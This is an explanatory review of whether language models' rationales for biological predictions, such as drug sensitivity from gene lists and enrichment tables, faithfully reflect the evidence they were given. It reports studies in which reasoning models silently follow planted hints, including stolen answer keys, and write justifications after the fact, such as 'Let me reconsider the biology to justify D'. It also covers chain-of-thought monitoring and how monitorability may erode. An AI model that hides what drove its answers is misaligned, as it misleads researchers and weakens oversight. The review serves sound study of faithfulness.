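# Do language models' explanations of biological predictions reflect the evidence they were given?

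## What it means for an explanation to be faithful to gene-set evidence

A drug, a virus or a change in DNA alters the activity of many of a cell's genes, and one experiment can produce a list of hundreds. Biologists usually interpret such a list by comparing it with databases of known pathways, the chains of molecular events by which cells grow, divide and respond to signals. Since about 2023 they have also used large language models, programs that generate text after training on vast amounts of it, including much of the biomedical literature. A researcher puts the genes and some pathway evidence into a prompt, and the model returns a prediction with an explanation, or rationale, that typically names a mechanism. That mechanism may not be the reason for the prediction. Most of the experiments that test for this are from 2025 and 2026.

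### One prompt, four possible sources of its answer

Suppose that a prompt lists 50 genes whose activity fell after researchers treated A375 cells, a laboratory line grown from a human melanoma, with the cancer drug trametinib. A table below the list shows enriched pathways, which are pathways with more genes in the list than expected by chance. The top row is MAPK signalling, a chain of enzymes that passes growth signals to the cell's nucleus. Five of the pathway's 100 genes are in the list, with a p-value of 0.000005. The model must choose whether A375 cells are (A) sensitive to trametinib, meaning that the drug stops their growth, or (B) resistant. The model picks A. Its rationale is that trametinib blocks MEK, one of the enzymes in the MAPK chain, that the table shows the chain responding to the drug, and that the cells therefore need the chain to grow.

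This case is invented, but published benchmarks have a similar structure. *CellChain* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fixes the question, the candidate answers and the output format, and varies the block of molecular, pathway and gene-activity evidence between them. In its drug task, the model is asked to pick which of two cell lines is more sensitive to a drug.

The answer about A375 is correct and the rationale reads well, but the enrichment table is only one possible source of the answer. A375 cells carry a well-known mutation in BRAF, the gene for the enzyme just before MEK in the chain. Papers have reported these cells' sensitivity to MEK-blocking drugs for more than a decade, so a model trained on those papers could answer correctly without the table. The order of the options could also have determined the answer. When Xia and colleagues reversed the order of the two cell lines in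 their drug task, 20.1% of the predictions changed, although the biology was identical. A model may also have a default answer that it gives when little in the prompt favors another. In a CellChain task about how badly cells need a given gene, with three possible answers, each of 18 models gave one answer to all 240 cases when the prompt contained minimal evidence.

Table, memory, order and default can all lead to option A, and the same rationale could follow any of them.

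### Gene sets, pathways and enrichment analysis

The row for MAPK signalling is based on a gene set, a list of genes grouped because they share a function or came out of the same experiment. Most functional gene sets come from a few public databases.

The Gene Ontology is a controlled vocabulary for what genes do. Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*, describe its three aspects: the molecular function of a gene's product (such as binding DNA to regulate other genes), the cellular component where the product works (such as the mitochondrion), and the biological process it contributes to (such as DNA replication). The ontology has 39,906 terms, 25,699 of them for biological processes. An annotation is a statement that a particular gene product has the function described by a particular term. The evidence for it may be a direct experiment or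 something weaker, such as the known function of a related gene. A reviewed set of annotations now covers 84% of human protein-coding genes, though only 47% have an annotation in all three aspects.

Reactome's basic unit is the reaction, which turns input molecules into output molecules that can be the input of the next reaction. In an example from *Eight quick tips for using the reactome knowledgebase* (Li, Milacic and colleagues, 2026), an enzyme cuts a precursor protein at the cell surface to release the growth factor EGF, EGF binds its receptor, EGFR, and the joined pair enters a further reaction. A pathway is a series of such reactions. In June 2026 Reactome held 16,423 reactions involving 11,694 of an estimated 20,533 human proteins. The September 2025 release grouped its reactions into 2,825 pathways, and Ragueneau, Gong and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The Reactome Knowledgebase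 2026* that it captures only a fraction of human molecular physiology. A pathway's absence from an enrichment table may therefore reflect a gap in the database rather than the biology of the cell.

Enrichment analysis compares an experiment's gene list with every set in a gene-set database. *A practical guide to functional enrichment analysis* (Schuster de Oliveira, Giron dos Santos and Feltes, 2026) sorts the methods into four classes, some of which use information about how strongly each gene changed or how a pathway's members connect. The oldest and simplest class, overrepresentation analysis, needs only the gene list.

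The calculation behind the MAPK row goes like this. There are 20,000 genes in all, 100 of them in the pathway and 50 in the list. If the list were a random draw, the expected overlap would be 50 × 100 / 20,000 = 0.25 genes. The probability that exactly k pathway genes turn up in the list is

P(k) = C(100, k) × C(19,900, 50 − k) / C(20,000, 50)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The top line counts the lists that contain k pathway genes and 50 − k others; the bottom line counts all possible lists of 50. A random list has no pathway gene about 78% of the time, one about 20% of the time and two about 2.4% of the time. For five, the formula gives 4.8 in a million. Adding the much smaller probabilities of six or more brings the total to 5.0 in a million, and that total is the p-value. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric test.

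The p-value depends heavily on which genes the analyst uses as the background. Schuster de Oliveira and colleagues advise against using the whole genome when the list comes from an experiment on gene activity, because genes that the experiment could not detect could not have entered the list. If the experiment detected only 10,000 genes, including all 100 pathway members, the expected overlap doubles to 0.5 and the p-value rises to about 130 in a million, some 27 times higher. The analyst must also account for the number of gene sets tested, most simply by multiplying the p-value by that number. The original 5 in a million becomes 0.014 across 2,825 Reactome pathways, still below the usual threshold of 0.05, but 0.13 across 25,699 biological processes. Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora (2024), in *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis*, found that some tools wrongly drop unannotated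 genes from the background and some undercount the tests they ran.

Even a properly computed p-value rules out only one explanation for the overlap, that the list is a random draw from the background. It does not identify the mechanism. Overrepresentation has no direction, since a pathway can score highly whether its genes rose, fell or changed in both directions. For that reason, *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show*, a 2026 study of a blood signature for sepsis, does not interpret its own enrichment results as pathway activation. The test also treats genes as independent, although five genes controlled by one regulator may fall together as a single event. *BIOME-Bench* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that enrichment scores also carry no information about the causal chain from a treatment to its effect, or about molecular states such as phosphorylation, the attachment of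 a phosphate group that switches many proteins on or off. The MAPK enzymes pass their signal along by phosphorylation, so the table omits the events that the rationale describes.

The list in the trametinib prompt includes genes such as DUSP6 and SPRY2, whose activity follows MAPK signalling and would be expected to fall when a drug blocks MEK. Their presence is good evidence that trametinib reached its target. It is much weaker evidence that the cells depend on that target, because a cell line with a second route to growth could produce the same row and go on dividing. The last step of the rationale infers dependence without addressing this possibility. The conclusion is still correct, which is a first reason to suspect that it came from something other than the table.

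### Chain of thought

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues give the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model applies the Pythagorean theorem, adding 25 and 144 to get 169 and taking the square root to get a hypotenuse of 13 cm, then adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text so far, so the final sum can use the 13 that the model has already written. Splitting a problem into steps often makes answers more accurate.

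A justification written after the answer cannot influence it. If the model has already answered "sensitive", the sentences that follow may still explain that prediction accurately, but the order does not ensure that they do. Some experiments deliberately collect such justifications. In *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*, Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026) prompt models that produce no reasoning before their prediction to identify the biological evidence that supports it.

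An explanation written before the answer can influence it, but may not. Barez and colleagues describe cases in which a model writes that the hypotenuse of a triangle is 16, then later adds 13 to the other two sides and gets the right perimeter, with no sign of a correction. The 13 did not come from the written step. They propose that every step in a justification should be causally relevant. If a step can be replaced with its negation and the answer stays the same, the step is irrelevant to the answer and does not belong in the justification. In the trametinib case, one would change "the MAPK chain responded" to "the MAPK chain did not respond" and let the model continue from there. If it still picks A, the original sentence was irrelevant to the answer. Experiments that plant hints in prompts apply the same idea to general reasoning models.

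Many researchers don't check whether a model's explanations are faithful. In a sample of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought, Barez and colleagues estimated that 244 treated it as a way of seeing how the model works. The share was higher among the medical papers, at 16 of 42.

### True, plausible, grounded and faithful

People who call a rationale "good" may mean any of four things. A rationale is true if the biology it states is right, and plausible if a knowledgeable reader would find it convincing. It is grounded if the supplied input supports its statements, and faithful if it correctly reports what led the model to its answer. We can check truth against the biology itself, plausibility by asking readers, grounding against the prompt, and faithfulness by examining how the model behaves.

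Plausible statements can be false. In an early test, *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function* (Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 was asked to explain what the members of a gene set have in common. As part of its supporting text, it wrote that the enzyme MMUT converts homocysteine to methionine, but MMUT works in the breakdown of methionine. How plausible an error seems also depends on the reader's expertise. Aleksander and colleagues report that when the Gene Ontology's curators evaluated term definitions written by language models, some were subtly wrong and only the more expert curators noticed.

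An explanation can be true without being grounded in the evidence the model was given. In *V2G*, Baichoo, Sarkar and Wang (2026) had a model decide which of four neighbouring genes accounts for a genetic link to LDL cholesterol. It chose APOB, the reference answer, and its rationales cited APOB's role as the structural protein of LDL particles. This is correct but was not in the prompt, which gave each gene a score and two flags, with the same flag values for all four. One rationale also cited a "lipid eQTL", a link between a DNA variant and gene activity in some lipid-related tissue, although the prompt named no tissue. The mention of LDL particles may still be faithful, because the model probably chose APOB based on remembered biology. The eQTL claim is harder to defend as true, grounded or faithful.

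A statement can also be grounded in the prompt but false. If the trametinib prompt contained a table from another cell line mislabeled as A375, a rationale that repeated the table's top row would be fully supported by the prompt but wrong about A375.

An explanation can be true, convincing and well grounded in the evidence without being faithful. If the model picked "sensitive" because of papers about A375 in its training data, a rationale based on the MAPK row could have all three qualities and still misreport where the answer came from. A faithful explanation can also be a poor argument. A model that wrote "I chose A because it came first" might be reporting accurately, but no biologist would accept that as a reason to believe the prediction.

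Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausibility from faithfulness, a distinction that later work often uses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". They thought it dangerous to confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual grounds. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind for that judge.

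The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility limits how experiments can measure faithfulness. Human ratings cannot measure it, because people who could see whether an explanation matched the model's process would not need the explanation. Correct answers supplied by people cannot measure it either, because an explanation can faithfully and usefully describe how the model made a mistake. Improvements in users' decisions are also not a measure of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, but the highlights would not show how the model reached its answers. A panel of biologists who score rationales is therefore measuring plausibility, and perhaps truth, however expert its members are.

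They also argued against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so it will always deviate from the process it describes on some input. It is more useful to measure how faithful rationales are for a given model, task or type of input. That seems right for gene-set evidence, where a model could well rely on the table for an obscure gene and on memory for a well-known one.

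### A second meaning of "faithful" in biology papers

Many papers on biological reasoning use "faithful" differently, to mean that an explanation agrees with a curated pathway. *PertReason* (Kim, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example. Its models predict whether a gene's activity will rise, fall or stay the same after a treatment, and write out the mechanism as a series of links from the treatment to the gene. The paper measures "mechanistic faithfulness" by comparing those links with a reference path from a knowledge graph, a database of known interactions. Edge recall is the share of the reference links that the model reproduces. Other scores measure whether the links form a connected path and whether the genes along it have functions similar to those of the genes in the reference. An explanation counts as correct if its links form a connected path and edge recall is at least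 0.5.

Wei and colleagues also write of "faithful" explanations in *BIOME-Bench*, where a second language model grades each explanation against a description of the mechanism from the literature. A separate score measures how many of the known interactions the explanation covers.

Reference agreement is a better name for what both benchmarks measure. It is a useful but rough check on truth, because a reference path may be only a good guess. Where a gene's activity rose or fell, Kim and colleagues keep the paths whose activating and inhibiting links add up to the change seen in the experiment. Such a path is compatible with the outcome, but the cell may not have used it. Reference agreement also doesn't measure what drove the model's answer, so a model that recalls the outcome and then recites the textbook pathway gets full marks for an unfaithful explanation, and one that accurately reports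 the mistaken mechanism it relied on gets a low score for a faithful one. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a thesis on models that explain answers about images, also warns against confusing a faithful explanation with the correct argument for solving a task.

Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful only if it reflects the decision process and its reasoning is sound. Under this even stricter definition, an accurate report of a bad inference is unfaithful. The narrower sense requires only an accurate report of what drove the answer, so it keeps faithfulness separate from whether the reasoning was sound.

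### Three basic tests

Nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy. These proxies rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem. For gene-set evidence, researchers rely mainly on three simple tests, each of which has critics.

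The most direct test is to delete the enrichment table, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged and ask the question again. This follows the erasure tests that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, in which erasing a part of the input that an explanation marks as decisive should change the decision. If the answer stays the same, it supports only a modest conclusion. Fang and colleagues list three possible reasons why an input has little effect: another input may support the same answer, the input may have little predictive value, or the model may be failing to use something useful. In the trametinib prompt, the gene list remains after the table is deleted, and a model could recognise DUSP6 and SPRY2 without the table.

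An evidence swap gives the model another case's evidence but keeps the question the same. The prompt's format and approximate length don't change, and we can predict which way the answer should change. For example, we could take the gene list and table from a trametinib-resistant cell line, where the table has no row for MAPK signalling, and present them as A375's. If the answer depends on the evidence, it should change from "sensitive" to "resistant". Xia and colleagues similarly exchange two cell lines' records of past drug responses. Fang and colleagues swap only part of the input, so that one prompt contains evidence from two different cells or proteins, and check which evidence the answer matches.

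The names-only control measures how accurately a model answers from memory, by giving it the same question with gene names but without the supplied evidence. If the model does as well as it does with the full prompt, its accuracy on the full prompt does not show that it used the evidence. Gene symbols are only labels when the task is to choose among candidate genes, but the gene list in the trametinib prompt is itself a measurement, so a strict control there would keep only the names of the drug and the cell line.

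Together, the tests come close to separating all four possible sources of the answer if the order of the options is also reversed, though no single test can separate them all. The table shows the pattern each source would produce if it were the only one, over many cases with equal numbers of sensitive and resistant lines.

| Source of the answers | Evidence removed | Evidence swapped | Names only | Options reversed |
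|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied evidence | Accuracy falls to guessing | Answers follow the new evidence | Accuracy at guessing | No change |
| Recall | No change | No change | Accuracy stays high | No change |
| Order of the options | No change | No change | Accuracy at guessing | Answers reverse |
| Default answer | No change | No change | Accuracy at guessing | No change |

Real models mix these sources, so real results fall between the rows.

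Accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many answers change, so experimenters also report a flip rate, the share of answers that change when the input changes. Xia and colleagues split it into three parts: wrong answers that become right (C), right answers that become wrong (D), and wrong answers that become different wrong answers (W). The flip rate is C + D + W, while the change in accuracy is only C − D. Suppose swapping the evidence corrects 12 answers in 100, makes 11 right answers wrong, and replaces 7 wrong answers with different wrong ones. Accuracy rises by only one point, but the flip rate is 30%, so the evidence clearly affects the answers.

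A flip rate measures how often the answer changes when the evidence is swapped. Faithfulness concerns the match between the answer and the rationale, so an experiment has to track both. If both change together after a swap, the result is consistent with faithfulness but does not prove it. If the answer changes while the rationale still cites the same mechanism, the rationale has omitted the new evidence's influence. The most telling result is an unchanged answer with a rationale that now cites whichever pathway heads the table, because the rationale is then following the prompt while the answer comes from something else.

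## Hidden-hint experiments on general reasoning models

Much of the evidence about unfaithful rationales comes from exam questions rather than gene lists. Researchers add a hint to a question and, when the model switches to the hinted answer, check whether its rationale mentions the hint. They mostly study reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 of these models and found that the chain of thought left out the hint in 30% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, with hints about the user's views. All 15 were less likely to report acting on the hint when it came from retrieved material than when it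 came in the user's message. However, when a hint is so complicated that the model has to work it out in writing, the chain of thought almost always shows the main steps of that work or mentions the hint.

### How the experiment works

Young follows a design from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. The model first answers a multiple-choice question with no hint. Suppose it picks B. The researchers ask again and add a hint that points to a different option, for example a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now picks C, they keep the case. If it picks anything else, they discard it. Another language model then reads the chain of thought in each remaining case and judges whether it mentions the hint and relies on it. The result is a mention rate:

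mention rate = (cases that moved to the hint and mention it) / (all cases that moved to the hint)

Young calls this number the faithfulness rate, although mentioning one influence is only part of reporting accurately what drove an answer.

Some of the answers would have moved without the hint, because a model does not always answer the same question in the same way. In such a case the chain of thought had no influence to report, and counting it as an omission makes the rate too low. Chen and colleagues estimate how many of these cases there are from the moves to options that the hint did not favour. Let n be the number of options, p the share of questions on which the answer moves to the hinted option, and q the share on which it moves to any other option. There are n − 2 of those other options. If chance moves spread evenly, q/(n − 2) of the questions would have ended on the hinted option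 anyway, and the share of moves that the hint really caused is

α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) × p)

The corrected rate is the mention rate divided by α, capped at 100%. For example, with four options, p = 30% and q = 6%, chance accounts for 3 of the 30 percentage points, so α is 0.9. A raw mention rate of 45% then becomes 50%.

When a model changes its answer by chance, it may not be equally likely to choose each of the other options. A model that gets a question wrong may well get it right on a second attempt, so when the hint points to the correct answer, some changes to that answer are not caused by the hint. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, avoided this problem in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It used only questions that a model had got wrong in all ten of ten attempts, and asked for a number instead of a letter so that guessing would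 rarely succeed.

### How often the chain of thought mentions the hint

Chen and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on questions from MMLU, an exam-style collection covering 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They used six kinds of hint, ranging from a user's guess to a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the model appeared to rely on it, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

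Young tested newer models whose weights anyone can download, with the same two collections and similar hints. Hints in words changed 10,276 answers, and the overall mention rate was 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference, and the rate also varied with the kind of hint.

| What the hint tells the model | Mention rate in Young's study |
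|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this letter | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key gives this option | 79.4% |

The sixth hint added no words and only moved the favoured option to the top of the list. It changed just 186 answers, and Young left it out of the comparison because a judge would have had no wording to look for. The omission matters for biology because reversing two options changed a fifth of the predictions in CellChain's drug task.

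These percentages depend heavily on the measurement method. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier 39%, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of a mention and updates to the model may have contributed. On the same texts, a keyword search backed by a panel of three other judges raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%. Comparisons between models or hints within one study are safer to rely on than any single figure.

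The results also depend on whether the judge reads the chain of thought or the final answer. With a cruder keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A biologist who reads only the final answer may therefore miss an influence mentioned in the chain of thought.

Gema and colleagues deliver hints in ways that are closer to how a model receives biological data. In one of their scenarios, a user asks about a county vote on resettling refugees, and the prompt also reveals the user's politics. This clue may be a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it may appear in the user's message or in a tool return, the text that a search or database sends back to the model. The judge checks whether the model says it decided to tailor its answer, which is a stricter test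 than whether it mentions the clue. Every model said this less often when the clue was in a tool return than in a user message, and less often when the clue was raw material than when it was a summary. The share of answers that followed the user's view without such a statement was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool returns than for user messages. Misreading the clue is unlikely to fully explain these differences, because all 11 models that took a separate reading test identified the user's view correctly more than 80% of the time.

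The researchers then instructed the models to attribute all relevant information to its source. The gap in unreported use between tool returns and user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because unreported use of the user's message increased. Enrichment results often reach a model as raw tool output, so asking the model to cite its sources may not be enough to ensure that it reports using those results.

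Some researchers think that mention rates make chains of thought look less faithful than they are. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that a hint often biases the reasoning as it proceeds, in which case the written steps contribute to the answer even though the reader cannot see what biased them.

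### Earlier tests on biased prompts and damaged reasoning

Turpin and colleagues had found the problem in 2023, before today's reasoning models, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one test, they put worked examples before the question and ordered each example's options so that the correct answer was always (A). Barez and colleagues recount that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose (A), and their chains of thought never mentioned the order. When Turpin's team wrote a suggested answer into the prompt, the models usually chose and justified it, and almost never acknowledged its influence.

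In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the chain of thought rather than the question. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks, cutting off each chain of thought after every sentence in turn and asking for the answer. If the model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning, the answer was probably determined before the reasoning. The chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

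The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's chain of thought. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain of thought, and the model carried the error through to 6% and chose a wrong option. Such errors changed many answers in algebra but few in school science. Two further tests suggested that the content of the reasoning helped the model. Giving it rows of dots instead of reasoning did not improve accuracy, and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original.

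On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. The larger model could presumably answer more of the questions without reasoning.

### When a model has to reason in writing

The contrast between algebra and school science leads to the main argument in favour of chains of thought. A model performs a limited amount of computation before it writes each token. It can act on "the answer is C" within that limit, so it does not have to mention the hint. When a problem has too many successive steps for that limit, the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them, so the text must include some of the computation that produces the answer.

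METR tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B, using maths problems that the models could not solve and 131 clues to the answers. The researchers first checked how well each model could interpret a clue without a chain of thought. Every model easily interpreted three simple hints from Anthropic's earlier tests without one. Other clues were harder, such as a note attached to a piece of software that gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. Among 21,272 runs with clues that a model could not use without a chain of thought, METR found only three in which the chain of thought was plausibly unfaithful.

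METR here counts a chain of thought as faithful if it mentions the clue or shows every major step from the clue to the answer, which is a looser standard than accurately reporting what drove the answer. In METR's hypothetical example, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This passes because the full calculation is shown, even though the model made up the dream. When METR required the chain of thought to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. The necessity argument therefore gives good reason to expect the steps to be visible, but little reason to expect the model to report where they came from. A biological rationale needs to report that source accurately for readers to tell whether the prediction came from the enrichment table or from memory.

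Visible reasoning steps can still help detect when a model has used a clue. METR gave another model the problem and the chain of thought, but not the clue, and it detected 99.3% of the runs that had used one and wrongly flagged about 4% of those that had not. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of the clues, so METR wrote an unusual prompt to make the models use them. That prompt may also have encouraged the models to mention the clues.

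Later experiments support the link with difficulty. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) tested 11 models from six families. They followed simple hints without acknowledgement at well above the baseline rate, but followed hints that required computation at close to that rate. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) corrupted one step of a correct chain of thought and made the model continue from there. For Gemma-2-9B, a small model, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on a collection of harder reasoning tasks. Numerical errors in the multistep arithmetic in that collection led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time, so task difficulty mattered far more than the kind of error.

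When a hint is simple, whether a model will use it may be determined before the model writes anything. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin applied classifiers to a model's internal activity before the first word of its chain of thought. The classifiers predicted whether the model would use a hint as accurately as a language model that had read the entire text. Models can also solve a growing range of problems without writing out their reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found that stronger base models and some changes in architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought. They expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

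### How much of the benefit comes from nearby words

Even when a rationale influences the answer, the influence may not come from its argument. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) had a model write a rationale. They then shuffled its sentences, all its words, or blocks of three consecutive words, and placed the result in the prompt of a model that had to choose the answer. The table gives accuracy in one of their eight set-ups on broad exam questions (MMLU-Pro), medical exam questions (MedQA) and difficult mathematics (MATH-Hard).

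| Rationale supplied | MMLU-Pro | MedQA | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 74.1% | 12.0% |
| All words shuffled | 66.3% | 83.6% | 33.3% |
| Three-word blocks shuffled | 75.9% | 86.6% | 57.8% |
| Sentences shuffled | 79.2% | 87.5% | 68.8% |
| Intact | 79.7% | 87.7% | 70.7% |

On the medical questions, the rationale's words in shuffled order provided 70% of the benefit of the intact rationale, and shuffled three-word blocks provided 92%. In mathematics, the shuffled words provided only 36%. Removing sentences that stated the answer made little or no difference, so the model was not simply copying the conclusion. Wikipedia passages of similar length and subject brought almost no gain, so being on the same topic was not enough. Wang and Wei conclude that the benefit comes mainly from the words in the rationale and from which words are close together.

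This is compatible with the necessity argument, because the first model may have needed to reason in order while it wrote, and the shuffled text still contains the results. But it means that an answer that depends on a rationale may not depend on the rationale's logic. In the trametinib case, the phrase "BRAF mutation" near "MEK inhibitor" might be enough to favour "sensitive", even if the surrounding sentences don't form a valid argument that the cells depend on the pathway.

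### From hints to enrichment tables

These experiments apply most directly to influences that nobody asked the model to use, such as the order of the options or a leading phrase in the question. The problem also occurs on scientific questions. Dhoot quotes Claude Opus 4.8 on a question about gene regulation, where it first concluded that the answer should be A and then wrote, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D." It can also occur without a planted cue. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model may answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" A biological model biased toward answering yes could produce a separate mechanism for each of two incompatible predictions.

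A hint experiment takes the cases where the hint changed the answer and measures how many rationales mention it. When the prompt tells the model to use an enrichment table, nearly every rationale will mention the table, so we need to know how many of those mentions are accurate. Suppose the table determines the answer in 20 of 100 cases, and the rationale cites it in 95, including all 20. The mention rate for those 20 cases is 100%, but the table determines the answer in only 21% of the cases where the rationale cites it.

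The table also often matches what the model already knows, in which case the answer doesn't change. Hint experiments discard such cases, which can be most of the data. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (Meek, Sprejer et al., 2025) found that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases, and that many failed to mention the cue in these cases too.

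*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) reports that telling models a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain answer was right added a roughly constant amount, on average, to that answer's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. A hint can therefore influence a model without changing its answer. For example, adding 2 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 7.4. This raises an option at 25% to 71%, making it the model's choice, but an option already at 95% only rises to 99%, and the choice stays the same. If a table worked in a similar way, it would have little visible effect on a model that already associated A375 cells with sensitivity to trametinib. An evidence swap avoids this difficulty by making the table disagree with the remembered answer.

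The necessity argument is of limited use in such a familiar case, because a model can recall a well-known drug response without writing anything down. It would apply better if the model had to combine the directions of several genes along an unfamiliar pathway. Even then, the written steps could show how the model combined the facts without showing whether it took them from the table or from memory.

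## Explaining a bare list of genes

When a prompt includes an enrichment table, the model can draw its answer from the table or from memory. In a simpler task, the model receives only a list of gene symbols, names the function the genes share and explains its choice. It has to rely on memory, because a symbol such as KLHL3 means nothing to a model whose training text never mentioned the gene. The list determines which remembered facts are relevant. A faithful rationale would therefore report which genes led the model to the name and which ones it ignored or could not connect to a function.

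Hu and colleagues established this task in their January 2025 *Nature Methods* study, the one that contained the error about MMUT. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Mixtral Instruct and Llama 2 70B, all released in 2023. Current models are far stronger, so the success rates are mostly of historical interest, but later studies still use the study's prompt and tests.

### A name first, then the reasons

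Hu and colleagues tell the model in their prompt that it is an assistant to a molecular biologist, and ask it to critically analyze a system of interacting proteins using what it learned in training. The model must propose a short name for the most prominent process and give a confidence score from 0 to 1 that reflects the proportion of the genes that take part. If no process stands out, it should answer "System of unrelated proteins" with a score of 0. The prompt includes a worked example that names a set of five genes "Pancreatic development and glucose homeostasis" with a score of 0.96.

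The instructions tell the model to finish its analysis before proposing a name, which the researchers describe as encouraging a chain of thought. But they also tell it to put the name at the top, and the worked example begins with the name and the score. GPT-4 Turbo has no separate reasoning stage, so it chose a name before writing any of the analysis. The analysis is therefore a justification of that name rather than the chain of thought that produced it.

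Another instruction tells the model to group similar proteins and discuss how they work together, rather than list facts about each one. This makes the essays easier to read but also encourages the model to fit as many genes as possible into one theme.

### Recovering names that curators had chosen

The researchers took 1,000 biological processes from the Gene Ontology, each with 3 to 100 genes, and asked GPT-4 to name each process from its genes alone. A separate language model then scored how close in meaning GPT-4's name was to the curators' name. For the genes of "response to X-ray", GPT-4 proposed "DNA damage response and repair", which scored 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because that score is hard to interpret alone, the researchers also compared GPT-4's name with all 11,943 process names in the ontology. The curators' name was closer to GPT-4's than 99% of them were.

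GPT-4's name for a gene set counted as a close match if the correct name was more similar to it than at least 95% of the other names were. GPT-4 gave a close match for 60.3% of the sets. For another 13.1% it gave a broader concept, such as "lipid metabolism and trafficking" for a set that curators had named "negative regulation of triglyceride catabolic process". The 73% of names that the paper reports as similar includes both groups.

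This standard is lenient, because nearly 600 wrong names can be closer to GPT-4's answer than the right one. Randomly chosen names would still meet it only about 5% of the time, so GPT-4 clearly recognised many of the sets. But it may not have used the whole list, since two or three well-known DNA repair genes could be enough to suggest "DNA damage response and repair", whatever the other genes were.

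### Random and half-random lists

To test whether the models' confidence depended on the list, Hu and colleagues altered each of 100 gene sets in two ways, replacing half the genes with random ones in one version and all of them in the other. GPT-4 assigned zero confidence and no name to 87% of the fully random sets, but it rated 96% of the real sets at medium confidence or higher. This difference shows that GPT-4 was not simply finding a theme in every list.

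The other four models were often confident about random lists, and Llama 2's confidence did not fall significantly. Yet GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Mixtral Instruct were roughly as good as GPT-4 at naming real sets, so measuring only the accuracy of the names would not have revealed this difference.

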